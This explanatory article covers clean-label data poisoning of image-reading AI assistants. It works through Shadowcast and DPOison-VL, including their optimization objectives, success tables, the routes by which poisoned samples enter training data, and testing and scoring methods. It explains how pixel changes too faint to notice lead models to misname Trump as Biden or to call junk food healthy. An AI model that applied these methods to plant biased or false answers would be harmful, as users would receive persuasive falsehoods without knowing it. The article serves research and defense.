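# Poisoning image-reading AI assistants to misidentify people and spread persuasive falsehoods

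## What it means to implant a false answer in an assistant that reads pictures

A vision-language assistant is an AI model that takes a picture and a question and answers in free text. People ask such assistants what a dashboard light means, who is in a photograph, or whether a meal is good for them. In a data poisoning attack, an outsider slips prepared examples into the model's training data, and the trained model then gives an answer that the outsider chose. In some of these attacks, an ordinary user gets the false answer just by asking an ordinary question about an unaltered picture.

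In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) published two cases that later researchers revisited. For each case, Xu's team added 100 poisoned samples to a 3,500-sample training set for LLaVA-1.5, an open model that anyone can download and retrain. Given a photograph of Donald Trump and the question "Who is this person?", an unpoisoned copy named Trump. The poisoned copy identified him as the current U.S. president, Joe Biden, and added a correct remark about the suit and tie.

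The other photograph showed a hamburger and fries, and the question was whether the food was healthy. The unpoisoned copy answered no and gave calories, unhealthy fats and sodium as the reasons. A copy poisoned for this task answered yes and described fresh tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce, rich in vitamins and fiber. The poisoning had changed the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and not either photograph.

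### The parts of the assistant, and which of them training changes

Most of these assistants have three parts, which *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes. An image encoder E turns a picture x into lists of numbers, V = E(x), one for each patch of the picture. A connector P, which the paper calls a projector, converts each list into the format that the language model uses for words, giving Z = P(V). The language model then processes the converted patches and the question together, as if both were text, and writes an answer. The parts can differ greatly in size. In one system that Lee and colleagues built, the encoder has about 400 million parameters, the connector 50 million and the language model 743 billion.

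The language model receives only the encoder's numbers, passed on by the connector, and never the pixels. If two pictures produce nearly the same numbers, it has very little with which to tell them apart, however different they look to a person, so a small encoder can mislead a very large language model. Lee and colleagues also found that much of the recognition happens before the language model starts. A simple classifier that they trained on the connector's output separated objects from background almost as well as the language model's 78 layers allowed.

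Developers usually train the encoder and the language model separately, then join them. Visual instruction tuning is the stage in which the joined model learns from pictures paired with questions or instructions and good answers. *Byte Language Models* (2026) follows the standard recipe from the LLaVA project, which trains the connector alone on captioned pictures, then trains the connector and the language model together on instruction data. The encoder stays frozen (unchanged) throughout. Xu and colleagues also froze the encoder, and they trained the language model with LoRA, which reduces the computation needed by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of all the original ones.

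A frozen encoder helps the attacker, because anyone with a copy of it knows in advance what numbers it will produce for a prepared picture during training. But according to Lee and colleagues, most current models are made by updating the encoder and language model together. *ConvCue* (2026) updates the visual encoder on visual instruction data, and *GroundAnything* (2026) trains every part of the model at that stage. If the encoder changes during tuning, a picture prepared against its earlier version might be less effective. The main Shadowcast experiments kept the encoder frozen, so they don't show how much less. Still, samples that Xu and colleagues prepared with one model kept a good part of their effect on another model with a different encoder, so a modest change probably would not make them ineffective.

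Preference tuning comes later. Here the model learns from pairs of answers to the same question about the same picture, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Developers use it, among other things, to make assistants invent fewer objects that are not in the picture. A common method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of its starting point, π₀. For a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, it computes a margin:

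m = log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)]

The margin m grows when training raises the probability of the better answer, relative to its starting value, by more than that of the worse one. Training minimizes −log σ(βm), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β is a constant that the developer sets. Each pair therefore pushes the model toward one answer and away from the other. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) showed that an attacker can also exploit this push.

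### Samples, concepts and scores

A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker has prepared to change what the model learns. In visual instruction tuning, it consists of a picture and text. In preference tuning, it consists of a picture, a question, two answers and a label showing which answer is preferred.

The samples in these attacks are clean-label, meaning that the picture and text match when a person inspects them. One of the samples that made LLaVA-1.5 confuse Biden and Trump shows Biden giving a speech at a podium, and its text describes the same scene. A cruder, dirty-label attack would attach Biden's name to a photograph of Trump, which any reviewer who looked would catch. A clean-label sample can still teach a wrong answer because the attacker alters the picture too faintly for a person to notice, but enough to change the numbers the encoder produces from it.

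The term "clean-label" comes from research on classifiers. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines it to mean that a human labeler would agree with the label on every sample. Free text has no single right label, so *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser standard, under which the response must make sense and read as a grammatical reply to its instruction. For preference data, Jian and Yang also require that the answer marked as better really is the better one for the picture.

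The original concept is what the user's picture really shows, such as Donald Trump, and the destination concept is what the attacker wants the assistant to say instead, such as Joe Biden. Xu and colleagues call the attack a Label Attack when the destination is a short name or label, and a Persuasion Attack when it is a misleading account in connected prose. Their two Label Attacks were meant to make the assistant identify Trump as Biden and a car's check-engine light as a low-fuel light. Their two Persuasion Attacks were meant to make it describe a hamburger as healthy food and playing video games as good for children's physical health. Even a wrong label can matter a good deal, as in Jian and Yang's task where the assistant calls a red traffic light green.

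The attack success rate is the share of test pictures of the original concept that get the attacker's answer. It has to be compared with the baseline rate, which is how often an unpoisoned model already gives that answer. Clean accuracy is the share of pictures of the destination concept that the poisoned model still answers correctly. An attacker wants it high, because a model that also misidentified Biden in photographs would draw attention. The poison rate is the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones, so 50 poisoned samples added to Xu and colleagues' 3,500 clean ones give a rate of about 1.4%. Researchers can score many Label Attacks by searching the answers for a name. For connected prose, they usually rely on a judge model, a language model that decides whether an answer counts as a success for the attacker.

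### Who has to do what, and when

Three better-known attacks can also make an assistant misbehave. They differ from this one mainly in what someone must do after the model is in use.

| Attack | Before release, the attacker | At the time of use, someone must | The bad answer reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning without a trigger | adds samples to the training data | do nothing | anyone who asks the question about the original concept |
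| Backdoor with a trigger | adds samples, or tampers with the training itself | put the trigger into the picture or the question | whoever submits an input with the trigger |
| Manipulated picture | does nothing | alter a picture and get it in front of the model | whoever asks about that picture |
| Jailbreak | does nothing | enter a prompt built to defeat the model's safety rules | the user who entered it |

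A backdoored model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger, which is a special mark or phrase. To plant the backdoor in *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes a clean-label data set and takes no part in the training, as in Shadowcast. Unlike a model poisoned by Shadowcast, though, the backdoored model behaves normally until somebody submits a picture containing the trigger. The same is true of *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), which also uses a frozen encoder and a set of 3,500 clean pairs. A backdoor suits an attacker who can choose the inputs, but it is a poor way to reach a stranger who uploads a photograph from a news site, unless the attacker has already planted the trigger there.

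Manipulating the picture itself requires no access to training. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) surveys many examples, including altered images that made Google's Bard assistant give wrong descriptions in 2023. But the attacker has to find an audience for each altered picture. Jailbreaks reach even fewer people, since the person who sees the forbidden output is normally the one who worked to get it. Xu and colleagues' main argument for worrying about poisoning is that it also reaches people who never try to jailbreak anything, which is most people.

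The boundaries between these attacks are less clear in the literature than in the table. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning as separate attacks. Fendley and colleagues instead use the term "identity trigger" when the attacker leaves the input unchanged. Jain and colleagues describe a backdoor that a topic of conversation activates without any added mark, which is hard to distinguish from poisoning without a trigger. The important difference in practice is whether the user's input has to contain anything that the attacker put there, which it does not in the Trump and hamburger cases.

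### What the attacker can do, and how samples get in

Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker can add a certain number of picture-and-text pairs to the training data and can obtain pictures of both concepts through an image search. The attacker cannot otherwise influence the training or modify the model afterwards, and every added pair must pass human inspection. The researchers test the attack both when the attacker has a copy of the assistant's image encoder and when the attacker knows nothing about the assistant's internals and prepares the samples with a different open model.

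Jian and Yang assume a better-informed attacker who has the exact weights from which preference tuning will start. They argue that developers often tune models whose weights are public. The assumption seems fair for a company that adapts a downloaded model, but less so for an assistant whose maker keeps the weights secret.

Both studies assume that an attacker can get the samples into the training data. The researchers added the samples themselves, so the experiments measure what happens afterward, not how hard it would be for an attacker to add them. An attacker could plausibly get samples in by several routes. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) write in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* that an attacker can publish and promote a data set that a developer then adopts, or work for the developer as a supplier of annotations. Shu and colleagues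 point to crowd-sourced projects in which volunteers sign up anonymously. Developers also gather pictures by crawling the web, and Jian and Yang note that preference data often comes from many sources, some external. Public data sets are plentiful. Fendley and colleagues count more than 100,000 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

Developers check tuning data more carefully than the bulk text and pictures used in earlier training. Xu and colleagues concede this, so they insist on samples that look correct. Some current practice is stricter than their scenario. Lee and colleagues took pictures from 13 public sources but had another model write all the questions and answers, and they recorded each picture's origin, license and checksum (a fingerprint of the file). An outsider's picture could still have reached training this way, but an outsider's caption could not.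 The checksum would not reveal a picture that was poisoned before it was recorded, because it only shows whether the file has changed since then.

Yan and colleagues note in a footnote that the attacker could also be the developer, who could prefer poisoned training to a hidden instruction because users sometimes extract hidden instructions.

### From image classifiers to preference data

The method predates image-reading assistants. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, poisoned image classifiers, models that sort pictures into fixed categories, without controlling the labels. One poisoned picture was enough to change the result for one chosen test picture when a developer reused an existing network and retrained it for a new task, but the attack took about 50 when the developer trained the whole network. The attacker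 needed full knowledge of the model. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, then prepared pictures that worked on classifiers the attacker could not inspect. Both attacks could only cause a wrong category, because a classifier can't produce anything else.

Language models learn new behavior from little data during instruction tuning, sometimes from around 10,000 conversations, so a small number of bad examples has more influence. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites an early attack by Wan and colleagues that planted hidden triggers with as few as 100 samples. In June 2023 Shu and colleagues presented AutoPoison, which uses a second language model to write the poisoned responses. They used it to make models mention McDonald's in unrelated answers or refuse harmless requests with plausible excuses.

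A month later, Yan and colleagues described virtual prompt injection, which makes a model answer as though the user had added an instruction that the user never wrote. They replaced 52 of the 52,000 training examples (0.1%) for a model called Alpaca, and the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. The questions were ordinary, such as a request to analyze Biden's health care plan. When the researchers read the slanted answers, they found the bias hard to spot without outside references.

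A reviewer who reads a text-only poison sample can see the slant or brand name in it. In February 2024, Xu and colleagues got around this with Shadowcast, which hides the harmful part in the picture and keeps the text true to what a person sees there. They call it the first poisoning attack on vision-language models that works on harmless, everyday prompts. Earlier researchers had poisoned models that match pictures with captions, but they used mismatched pairs. Shadowcast took its method of altering pictures from classifier research of 2018 and 2019. In the Trump task, it succeeded on over 95% of test photographs with little more than 50 samples.

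In October 2026 Jian and Yang extended the attack to preference tuning, on the newer Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models. Earlier attacks on preference data had targeted text-only models and corrupted the data openly, for instance by swapping the better and worse answers. Jian and Yang altered only the pictures and left every question, answer and ranking correct. In their version of the Trump task, a poisoned pair shows Biden and ranks an answer naming Biden above one naming Trump, as an honest annotator would. The older way of altering pictures worked poorly in preference tuning, so they devised another.

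## How samples that look correct teach a wrong answer

Shadowcast works because the language model receives only the encoder's numbers, not the picture a person inspects. Xu and colleagues make those numbers resemble the original concept's while the picture still shows the destination concept. A caption that correctly describes the visible picture therefore mislabels the numbers the language model receives.

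### Matching one picture's numbers to another's

The attacker takes a picture of the destination concept, x_d, such as a photograph of Joe Biden, and pairs it at random with a picture of the original concept, x_o, such as a photograph of Donald Trump. A computer search then adjusts the Biden photograph slightly, many times over, to produce the poisoned picture x_p. The published objective is:

minimize ‖E(x_p) − E(x_o)‖₂ over x_p, subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖∞ ≤ ε

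E is the image encoder. The first expression is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, and minimizing it produces a picture whose encoding is as close as possible to that of the Trump photograph. The second is the largest change to any pixel value, which the constant ε caps so that the picture still looks like the Biden photograph. The objective includes neither the language model nor any text, so an attacker who has a copy of the encoder doesn't need the rest of the assistant.

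Suppose an encoder reduced every picture to two numbers, and gave (9, 1) for the Trump photograph and (1, 8) for the Biden photograph. The distance between them is √(8² + 7²), or about 10.6. After the search, the altered Biden photograph gives (8.5, 1.5), only about 0.7 from the Trump photograph. The attacker attaches a caption that names Biden. During tuning, the language model receives (8.5, 1.5) with that caption, and training adjusts its weights to make Biden's name more likely for those numbers.

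Later a user uploads a different photograph of Trump, which the encoder turns into (9.2, 0.8). That is a distance of about 1 from the poisoned sample and almost 11 from the unaltered photograph of Biden, so the assistant answers "Joe Biden". Real photographs of Biden still give numbers near (1, 8). The poisoned samples added no false association there, so the assistant still names Biden correctly.

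A change too faint to see can move the numbers this far because a photograph has a great many pixel values, and small changes to all of them add up. Suppose the first of the two numbers were a weighted sum of 100,000 pixel values, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.0001. Raising every positively weighted value by one unit, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and lowering every negatively weighted one by the same amount would raise the sum by 10. Real encoders are more complicated than a weighted sum but have the same weakness.

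A single sample would affect answers only for images that the encoder places close to one Trump photograph. Because the attacker pairs many pictures at random, the samples spread over the region where the encoder places photographs of Trump. This allows the attack to work on photographs the attacker never had. Xu and colleagues tested each task on 200 pictures that they had not used to prepare the samples. The toy example also suggests that correctly captioned photographs of Trump in the same training set would pull the answers for that region back toward the truth.

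Researchers disagree about how noticeable the changes to the pictures are. Xu and colleagues call the altered pictures almost indistinguishable from the originals and print examples, but their human evaluators rated the assistants' answers, not the pictures. *CBV* shows Shadowcast pictures with visible specks of noise in the background. But its researchers were promoting a rival method, and they seem to have allowed pixel changes about three times as large as Xu's team did, which could explain the specks.

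### Why the caption has to make an argument

The model learns what the caption says and applies it to a concept determined by the altered picture. For a Label Attack, the caption needs little more than a name. A Persuasion Attack needs more, because an accurate caption can easily leave out the attacker's point.

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a salad so that the encoder turns it into numbers like those for a hamburger. A plain caption might describe a bowl of avocados, tomatoes and zucchini on a wooden table. Training on this pair makes the model more likely to produce those words when it receives hamburger-like numbers. The assistant might then get the ingredients wrong, but the caption contains no claim about health, so it would probably do little to change the assistant's answer when a user asks whether the meal is healthy. Xu and colleagues warn that such a caption can make a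 sample much weaker.

They therefore prepare the text in two stages. One model describes the picture, and a language model then rewrites the description to emphasize the destination concept while keeping it true to the picture. One published sample describes avocados, tomatoes and zucchini as parts of a healthy meal that provide fiber, vitamins and essential amino acids, and a sandwich beside them as rich in protein. Another describes a platter of fruit and almonds as providing the same nutrients.

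Repetition probably explains much of the effect. A language model learns by predicting the next word. The foods change from one sample to the next, so the model can't reliably predict any of them, but "healthy", "vitamins" and "fiber" keep recurring. The poisoned assistant's answers fit this explanation. When shown a hamburger and fries, it described a protein-rich meat and fresh vegetables, including broccoli, which together supplied vitamins, fiber and minerals. Broccoli appears in neither of the two published sample texts, but the nutritional argument is nearly the same. The assistant had learned from descriptions, yet it also answered a direct "yes" to a question that the tuning data did not contain.

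In the video game task, the poisoned assistant picked up the samples' conclusion more clearly than their reasons. The two published sample texts describe children playing soccer as focused and happy, and call the activity excellent for their physical health. Asked about a girl playing a video game, the assistant answered that games can improve hand-eye coordination, reflexes and motor skills, none of which the soccer texts mention. It had presumably learned such arguments in its earlier training, and used them once the poisoning had pushed it toward "yes". If so, an attacker doesn't have to write every argument the assistant will make.

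The poisoned assistant also repeats stock phrases from the samples. One Biden sample calls him the current U.S. president and mentions his suit and tie, and the assistant gave exactly the same sentence, with both details, for two different photographs of Trump. The automatic rewriting can also produce text that a careful reviewer might question, such as another Biden sample that describes him in a military uniform, holding a sword and looking like Napoleon.

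Xu and colleagues explain why they rewrite the captions and show examples, but they did not compare a model trained on rewritten captions with one trained on plain captions, so the effect of the rewriting remains unmeasured.

The rewriting has also led to a dispute over terms. *CBV* reserves "clean-label" for attacks that leave an existing caption unchanged, so it classifies Shadowcast as dirty-label. This stricter definition matters for a developer who, like Lee and colleagues, accepts outside pictures but no outside captions. The developer's captioning model might even provide protection by accident. If the model's encoder resembled the attacker's, the model could label the altered Biden photograph as Trump, and the sample would then teach the right answer.

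### Turning a correct preference into a wrong one

DPOison-VL, Jian and Yang's attack on preference tuning, needs no persuasive captions. Before tuning, the researchers ask the model about pictures of Biden and pictures of Trump, and build the preference pairs from its answers. In one published example, the picture shows Biden smiling behind two microphones. The preferred answer names Biden and mentions the microphones. The rejected answer, which the model gave for a different photograph, names Trump and describes a dark suit and a blue tie.

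With an unaltered picture of Biden, this pair correctly teaches the model to favor "Biden" over "Trump". But the model uses the same weights for every picture, so training on one picture also affects its answers about others. Jian and Yang alter the Biden picture so that this side effect pushes the model's answers about photographs of Trump in the wrong direction.

Attackers craft these samples by comparing gradients. A gradient is a list with one number for each adjustable weight, showing how fast some quantity changes as that weight increases. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of the loss's gradient from the weights to lower the loss.

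The attacker wants to lower a different quantity, T. To compute it, the attacker takes unaltered photographs of Trump and subtracts the log-probability of an answer naming Biden from that of an answer naming Trump, after adjusting both for length, then averages the results. While T is positive, the model on average favors the true answer for these photographs. Once T falls below zero, it favors the false one. If g_T is the gradient of T and g_p is the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the poisoned pairs, their alignment is:

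A = (g_T · g_p) / (‖g_T‖ ‖g_p‖)

The dot stands for multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the products. Dividing by the lengths of the lists gives A, which lies between −1 and 1. When A is close to 1, a training step that fits the model to the correct preferences for the Biden pictures also lowers T. The attacker searches for small pixel changes that raise A.

A model with only two weights shows the effect. Suppose g_T is (3, 4) and the unaltered picture gives a g_p of (4, −3). The products of their matching entries are 12 and −12, which add up to 0, so A is 0 and training on the pair doesn't change the answers about Trump. If altering the picture changes g_p to (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and A is 24/25, or 0.96. A training step of size 0.01 then lowers T by about 0.24. If T started at 0.6, three such steps would make the wrong name more likely than the right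 one.

In real training, however, the gradients change as the weights move, and the clean pairs also influence the model. Jian and Yang prove that the preference will still flip if the initial alignment is strong enough to overcome both effects. Their proof assumes plain gradient descent, but their experiments used AdamW, a different update rule, so the proof makes the result plausible but the experiments are needed to establish it.

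Both gradients depend on the weights of the whole model, so they differ between models. When Jian and Yang used pictures prepared for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, to poison three other models, those models gave the wrong name for between 12.5% and 20.5% of the Trump photographs. With unaltered pictures in the same pairs, the rate was at most 0.5%.

### Comparing the methods on one model

Jian and Yang also ran several kinds of poisoning against Qwen3-VL-2B itself. The table shows the attack success rate for each kind at each poison rate, as scored by a judge model and averaged over three training runs.

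| What the attacker does | Trump named as Biden (2%) | Red car called blue (5%) | Red traffic light called green (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean preference tuning) | 0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Makes random pixel changes | 2.5% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Matches representations, as in Shadowcast | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Aligns gradients, then picks pairs at random | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| Aligns gradients, then picks the pairs with the largest predicted effect (DPOison-VL) | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
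| Openly swaps the preferred and rejected answers | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

The figure for random changes was 2.5%, so neither the preference pairs nor noise in the pictures did much harm. Most of the harm came from the particular pattern of pixel changes. Choosing the best pairs added another 5.6 percentage points in the Trump task.

The researchers swapped preferences openly by taking unaltered pictures of Trump and marking the answer naming Biden as the better one. This is about the most direct way to teach the mistake, and anyone who checked the pairs would notice. DPOison-VL came within four points of the open swap with pairs that a reviewer would approve. So a developer who checks every ranking in a preference data set and finds no errors still can't conclude that the data set is safe.

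Automated checks did not do much better. On the car and traffic-light tasks, Jian and Yang tried three filters that flag pictures with unusual representations. The best filter caught about 13% of the poisoned pictures when it discarded the most suspicious tenth of all the pictures. Discarding a tenth at random would catch 10%.

The poor result for representation matching is harder to explain. Training on an altered Biden picture with Trump-like numbers, in a pair that favors "Biden" over "Trump", seems like it should teach the mistake the attacker wants. Jian and Yang suggest that the method struggles because a full answer has a more detailed meaning than a classifier's label. That can't be the whole explanation, because Shadowcast used representation matching to change full answers in 2024.

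A more likely cause is how preference tuning learns. Instruction tuning raises the probability of every word in the caption, given the picture's numbers. DPO widens the gap between the probabilities of two answers, so the same altered picture produces a different adjustment to the weights. Gradient alignment accounts for that adjustment, but representation matching does not. Representation matching may also have worked less well on Qwen3-VL's encoder. Jian and Yang do not report how close the altered pictures came to their targets, so their figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

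For the same reason, the 12.5% does not refute the 2024 result. Xu and colleagues used a different model and training stage, and their captions were written to stress the destination concept. The comparison shows that representation matching works poorly in this preference-tuning setup. Finding out how well it works in instruction tuning on Qwen3-VL would require tuning that model on Shadowcast's pictures and captions, which Jian and Yang did not do.

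### Attempts to repeat the 2024 result

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the original Shadowcast experiment on a current model. Xu and colleagues also succeeded with MiniGPT-v2, but that model, like LLaVA-1.5, dates from 2023. Later researchers have mostly used Shadowcast as a baseline for their own backdoor attacks, and modified it for that purpose.

Shadowcast's worst result comes from *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of 12 attacks, where the attack scored 0.0% on both LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *BackdoorVLM* attributes the failure to the task, which was to make the assistant call a car a banana. Shadowcast was designed to swap similar things, such as one politician for another. The failure can't be explained by newer models being harder to attack, because Xu and colleagues had succeeded on LLaVA-1.5.

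Their training data may have mattered as much. They mixed about 200 poisoned samples into 20,000 clean ones, a rate of about 1%, and drew the clean ones partly from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They also kept correct examples of cars so that a backdoored model would misbehave only when the trigger was present. That makes sense for a backdoor, but Shadowcast has no trigger and is supposed to change the answer for every car, so these examples taught the model the answer that the poisoned samples were meant to replace. They play the same role as the correctly captioned photographs of Trump in the two-number example.

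The 0.0% result may still mean that a developer whose data include plenty of correct examples of a concept has some protection against this attack, since cars are far more common in training pictures than any one politician. But the benchmark changed the concepts, the data and the poison rate together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the failure.

*CBV* reports much higher success rates for Shadowcast, again in a different test. The researchers used a poison rate of 5% to try to make a model call people dogs whenever a picture contained a trigger. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Shadowcast succeeded on 57.3% of triggered pictures when the model wrote captions and 65.0% when it answered questions. On LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 57.8% and 63.8%. The newer Qwen model was no more resistant than LLaVA-1.5, which is some reason to expect that the original 2024 attack would still work on Qwen. But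 this test measured success only on pictures with an added trigger, whereas the original attack worked on unaltered pictures.

Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) also use Shadowcast as one of their baselines in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, and the models they attack include the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They group Shadowcast with attacks that need a pixel-level trigger, although it changes pixels only in the training pictures. Theirs is another test of a modified attack, because they train only the connector between the encoder and the language model, while Xu and colleagues trained the language model.

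A proper replication would not be difficult. It would tune a recent open model on the kind of samples Shadowcast used, then ask ordinary questions about unaltered pictures. The most useful version would also vary the number of correct examples of the original concept in the clean data, since that is the most likely explanation for the gap between the 2024 success and the benchmark's zero success rate.

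## Testing whether the assistant names the wrong person

An assistant that calls Donald Trump "Joe Biden" may not have been poisoned. Unpoisoned models also misidentify people, and training on ordinary photographs of Biden might make a model more likely to say his name. Some models refuse to name anyone, which can hide a successful attack. A good test has to separate these cases, so much of the work comes before anyone queries the poisoned model.

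### Setting up the test

The tester first chooses two people and checks that the unpoisoned model can name both. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *VLMs Need Words* before testing how well models match faces. They showed each model four pictures of each celebrity and counted the celebrity as known if the model named them correctly in at least one. A poisoning test needs a stricter standard. The simplest is to keep only the test pictures in which the unpoisoned model names the person correctly, so that every later error is a change from its original answer.

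The choice of people also affects how hard the attack is. Biden and Trump are both older white men who often appear in dark suits at podiums, so the encoder may already place their photographs fairly close together. Xu and colleagues tested only this pair, and Jian and Yang reused their photographs, so all the identity results come from misnaming Trump as Biden. A broader test would include people who look less alike, and someone less famous, such as a candidate for local office. A model's training data probably includes few captioned photographs of a local candidate. That might make a wrong name easier to teach, but the model might also have been unable to name the candidate correctly before the attack.

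The test pictures must be ones the attacker did not use. Xu's team gathered more than 500 pictures per concept through Google's image search, discarded the poor and irrelevant ones by hand, and set aside 200 for testing. Jian and Yang used 277 photographs of each man to prepare their samples and another 200 of each for testing. With politicians, near-duplicates are a bigger risk than exact copies. Press photographers take dozens of almost identical pictures at a single speech, and a random split could put some in each set. The success rate would then partly measure how well the attack works on pictures the attacker already had. Splitting the collection by event would avoid this.

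The tester should also settle the wording of the questions before seeing any results, since a choice made afterward could exaggerate or hide the attack's effect. Xu and colleagues' main question was "Who is this person?" Real users might instead ask for a caption, or ask what the man in the picture is known for. Some would ask "Is this Donald Trump?", which makes the attack harder because the question supplies the right name. That question also needs its own scoring rule, because a plain "no" means the attack succeeded even though the answer contains no name.

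Next, the tester trains three copies of the model with the same settings. The first gets only the clean data, the second gets the clean data plus the poisoned samples, and the third gets the clean data plus the same samples with unaltered pictures. The first copy gives the baseline rate. The third lets the tester separate the effect of the extra text about Biden from that of the hidden changes to the pictures.

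That last copy is easy to leave out, but it shows whether the captions alone can cause the error. Suppose 100 captions that name Biden go into a training set of 3,500, as in some of the Shadowcast runs. Even with unaltered photographs, the model might learn that a man in a suit and tie is usually Biden, and then misname Trump. Xu and colleagues compared their poisoned models with a clean one but published no result for unaltered samples, so their success rates could include some of this effect. The captions probably aren't the main cause, because the attack generally became weaker when the pictures were prepared with a different model's encoder. That would be hard to explain if the captions alone caused the misnaming.

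Jian and Yang trained on unaltered samples, and this changed the models in a way they would have missed by comparing with the original model. They attacked three models with pictures prepared for Qwen3-VL-2B, and the table shows how often these models answered "Biden" for photographs of each man.

| Model | Photographs | Before preference tuning | Tuned with unaltered samples | Tuned with poisoned samples |
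|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Biden | 68.0% | 85.0% | 84.5% |
| | Trump | 0.5% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Biden | 0.0% | 15.0% | 12.0% |
| | Trump | 0.0% | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | Biden | 15.0% | 46.5% | 48.5% |
| | Trump | 0.5% | 0.5% | 20.5% |

Tuning with unaltered samples made all three models much better at naming Biden, presumably because the samples repeatedly trained them to give his name. The hidden changes in the poisoned pictures added almost nothing to that improvement, but they caused nearly all of the false answers about Trump.

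### Checking for side effects

An attack that damages the model in obvious ways won't go undetected for long, so the tester also measures what else has changed. The first check is clean accuracy, the share of Biden photographs that the model still names correctly. For Qwen3-VL-2B, Jian and Yang's main model, clean accuracy was 88.5% after clean preference tuning and 86.0% after poisoning. Xu and colleagues published no clean accuracy for Biden.

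The tester should then try people outside the pair, such as other well-known politicians and strangers in suits. The encoder represents the altered Biden pictures much as it represents photographs of Trump, and presumably represents some other men's photographs similarly. Users would notice within a day if the poisoned assistant called all of these people Biden, but the error could last much longer if it misnamed only Trump. Neither team reports this check, though it would help show how targeted the attack is.

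Both teams measured general ability with two standard sets of questions. VizWiz consists of questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken, and GQA tests reasoning about the objects in a scene. Scores were nearly the same with and without poisoning. In Jian and Yang's traffic-light task, for example, Qwen3-VL-2B's score went from 37.9% to 37.6% on VizWiz and from 57.6% to 57.3% on GQA when the poison rate rose from zero to 5%.

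These results suggest that developers can't rely on routine testing to catch poisoning. They are also weak evidence that the model is otherwise undamaged. Neither test set is designed to check whether a model can name people, so a model could misname many politicians and keep its GQA score.

### Deciding which answers count

Xu and colleagues counted an answer as a success for the attacker if it mentioned Biden but not Trump. A computer can apply that rule automatically to thousands of answers, and anyone who repeats the count will get the same total. But the rule only tests whether names appear, and a name can appear in an answer for many reasons. The answers in this table are invented responses to a photograph of Trump and the question "Who is this person?"

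| Answer | Result by name matching | What a careful reader would decide |
|---|---|---|
| This is Joe Biden, speaking at a podium. | Success | Success |
| This is not Joe Biden, although the suit is similar. | Success | Failure: the answer denies that it is Biden |
| He looks a little like Joe Biden, but I can't tell who he is. | Success | Unclear: the answer only makes a comparison |
| A man in a dark suit is standing beside a Joe Biden campaign poster. | Success | Unclear: the name belongs to the background |
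| This is Joe Biden, who defeated Donald Trump in 2020. | Failure | Success |
| This is the 46th president of the United States. | Failure | Success: the description fits only Biden |
| This is Barack Obama. | Failure | Failure, although the name is wrong |
| I can't identify people from their faces. | Failure | Unclear: the assistant refused |

Name matching counts three successes that a reader would reject and misses two that a reader would count. Whether the total is too high or too low depends on how the model usually phrases its answers. The person a description refers to can also change over time. "This is the current U.S. president" was a false answer about a photograph of Trump in early 2024 and is a true one in December 2026.

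Jian and Yang used a judge model, GPT-6-luna, to avoid these problems. It receives the question, the attacker's answer and the assistant's response, but not the picture. It chooses "yes" if the response clearly gives the attacker's answer for the main person or object, "no" if it clearly gives another answer, and "unclear" if it refuses, hedges or mentions the attacker's answer only in passing. Its instructions are to ignore names that appear only in comparisons, historical context or the background. That would correct most of the errors in the table.

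A judge model can make mistakes, so Jian and Yang compared it with two other methods. For the Trump photographs, the judge gave a success rate of 79.8%. A simple rule that looks for the attacker's answer gave 79.5%, as did the researchers' own reading of the responses. The methods differed a little more on the Biden photographs, where the judge found 86.0% correct, the rule 84.5% and the researchers 83.5%. The largest gap in attack success was in the traffic-light task, where the judge found 98.0% and the researchers 95.5%.

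This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the three methods probably did not score exactly the same answers. A single run on 200 pictures can only produce multiples of 0.5%. Every score from the rule and from the researchers is such a multiple, but the judge's 79.8% is not, because it averages three runs. Equal totals can also hide disagreements about individual answers that cancel out. In a stronger check, outside readers would score a mixture of answers from clean and poisoned models without knowing which was which, and the paper would report how often they agreed with the judge on individual answers.

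Still, a serious scoring error seems unlikely here, because the poisoned models rarely gave complicated answers. One of Jian and Yang's published answers identifies Trump in a photograph as Joe Biden, the 46th president and a former vice president. The published Shadowcast answers are just as direct. Name matching works well on short, confident answers like these. It would be riskier with an assistant that writes several paragraphs and compares one politician with another.

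### The results for names and warning lights

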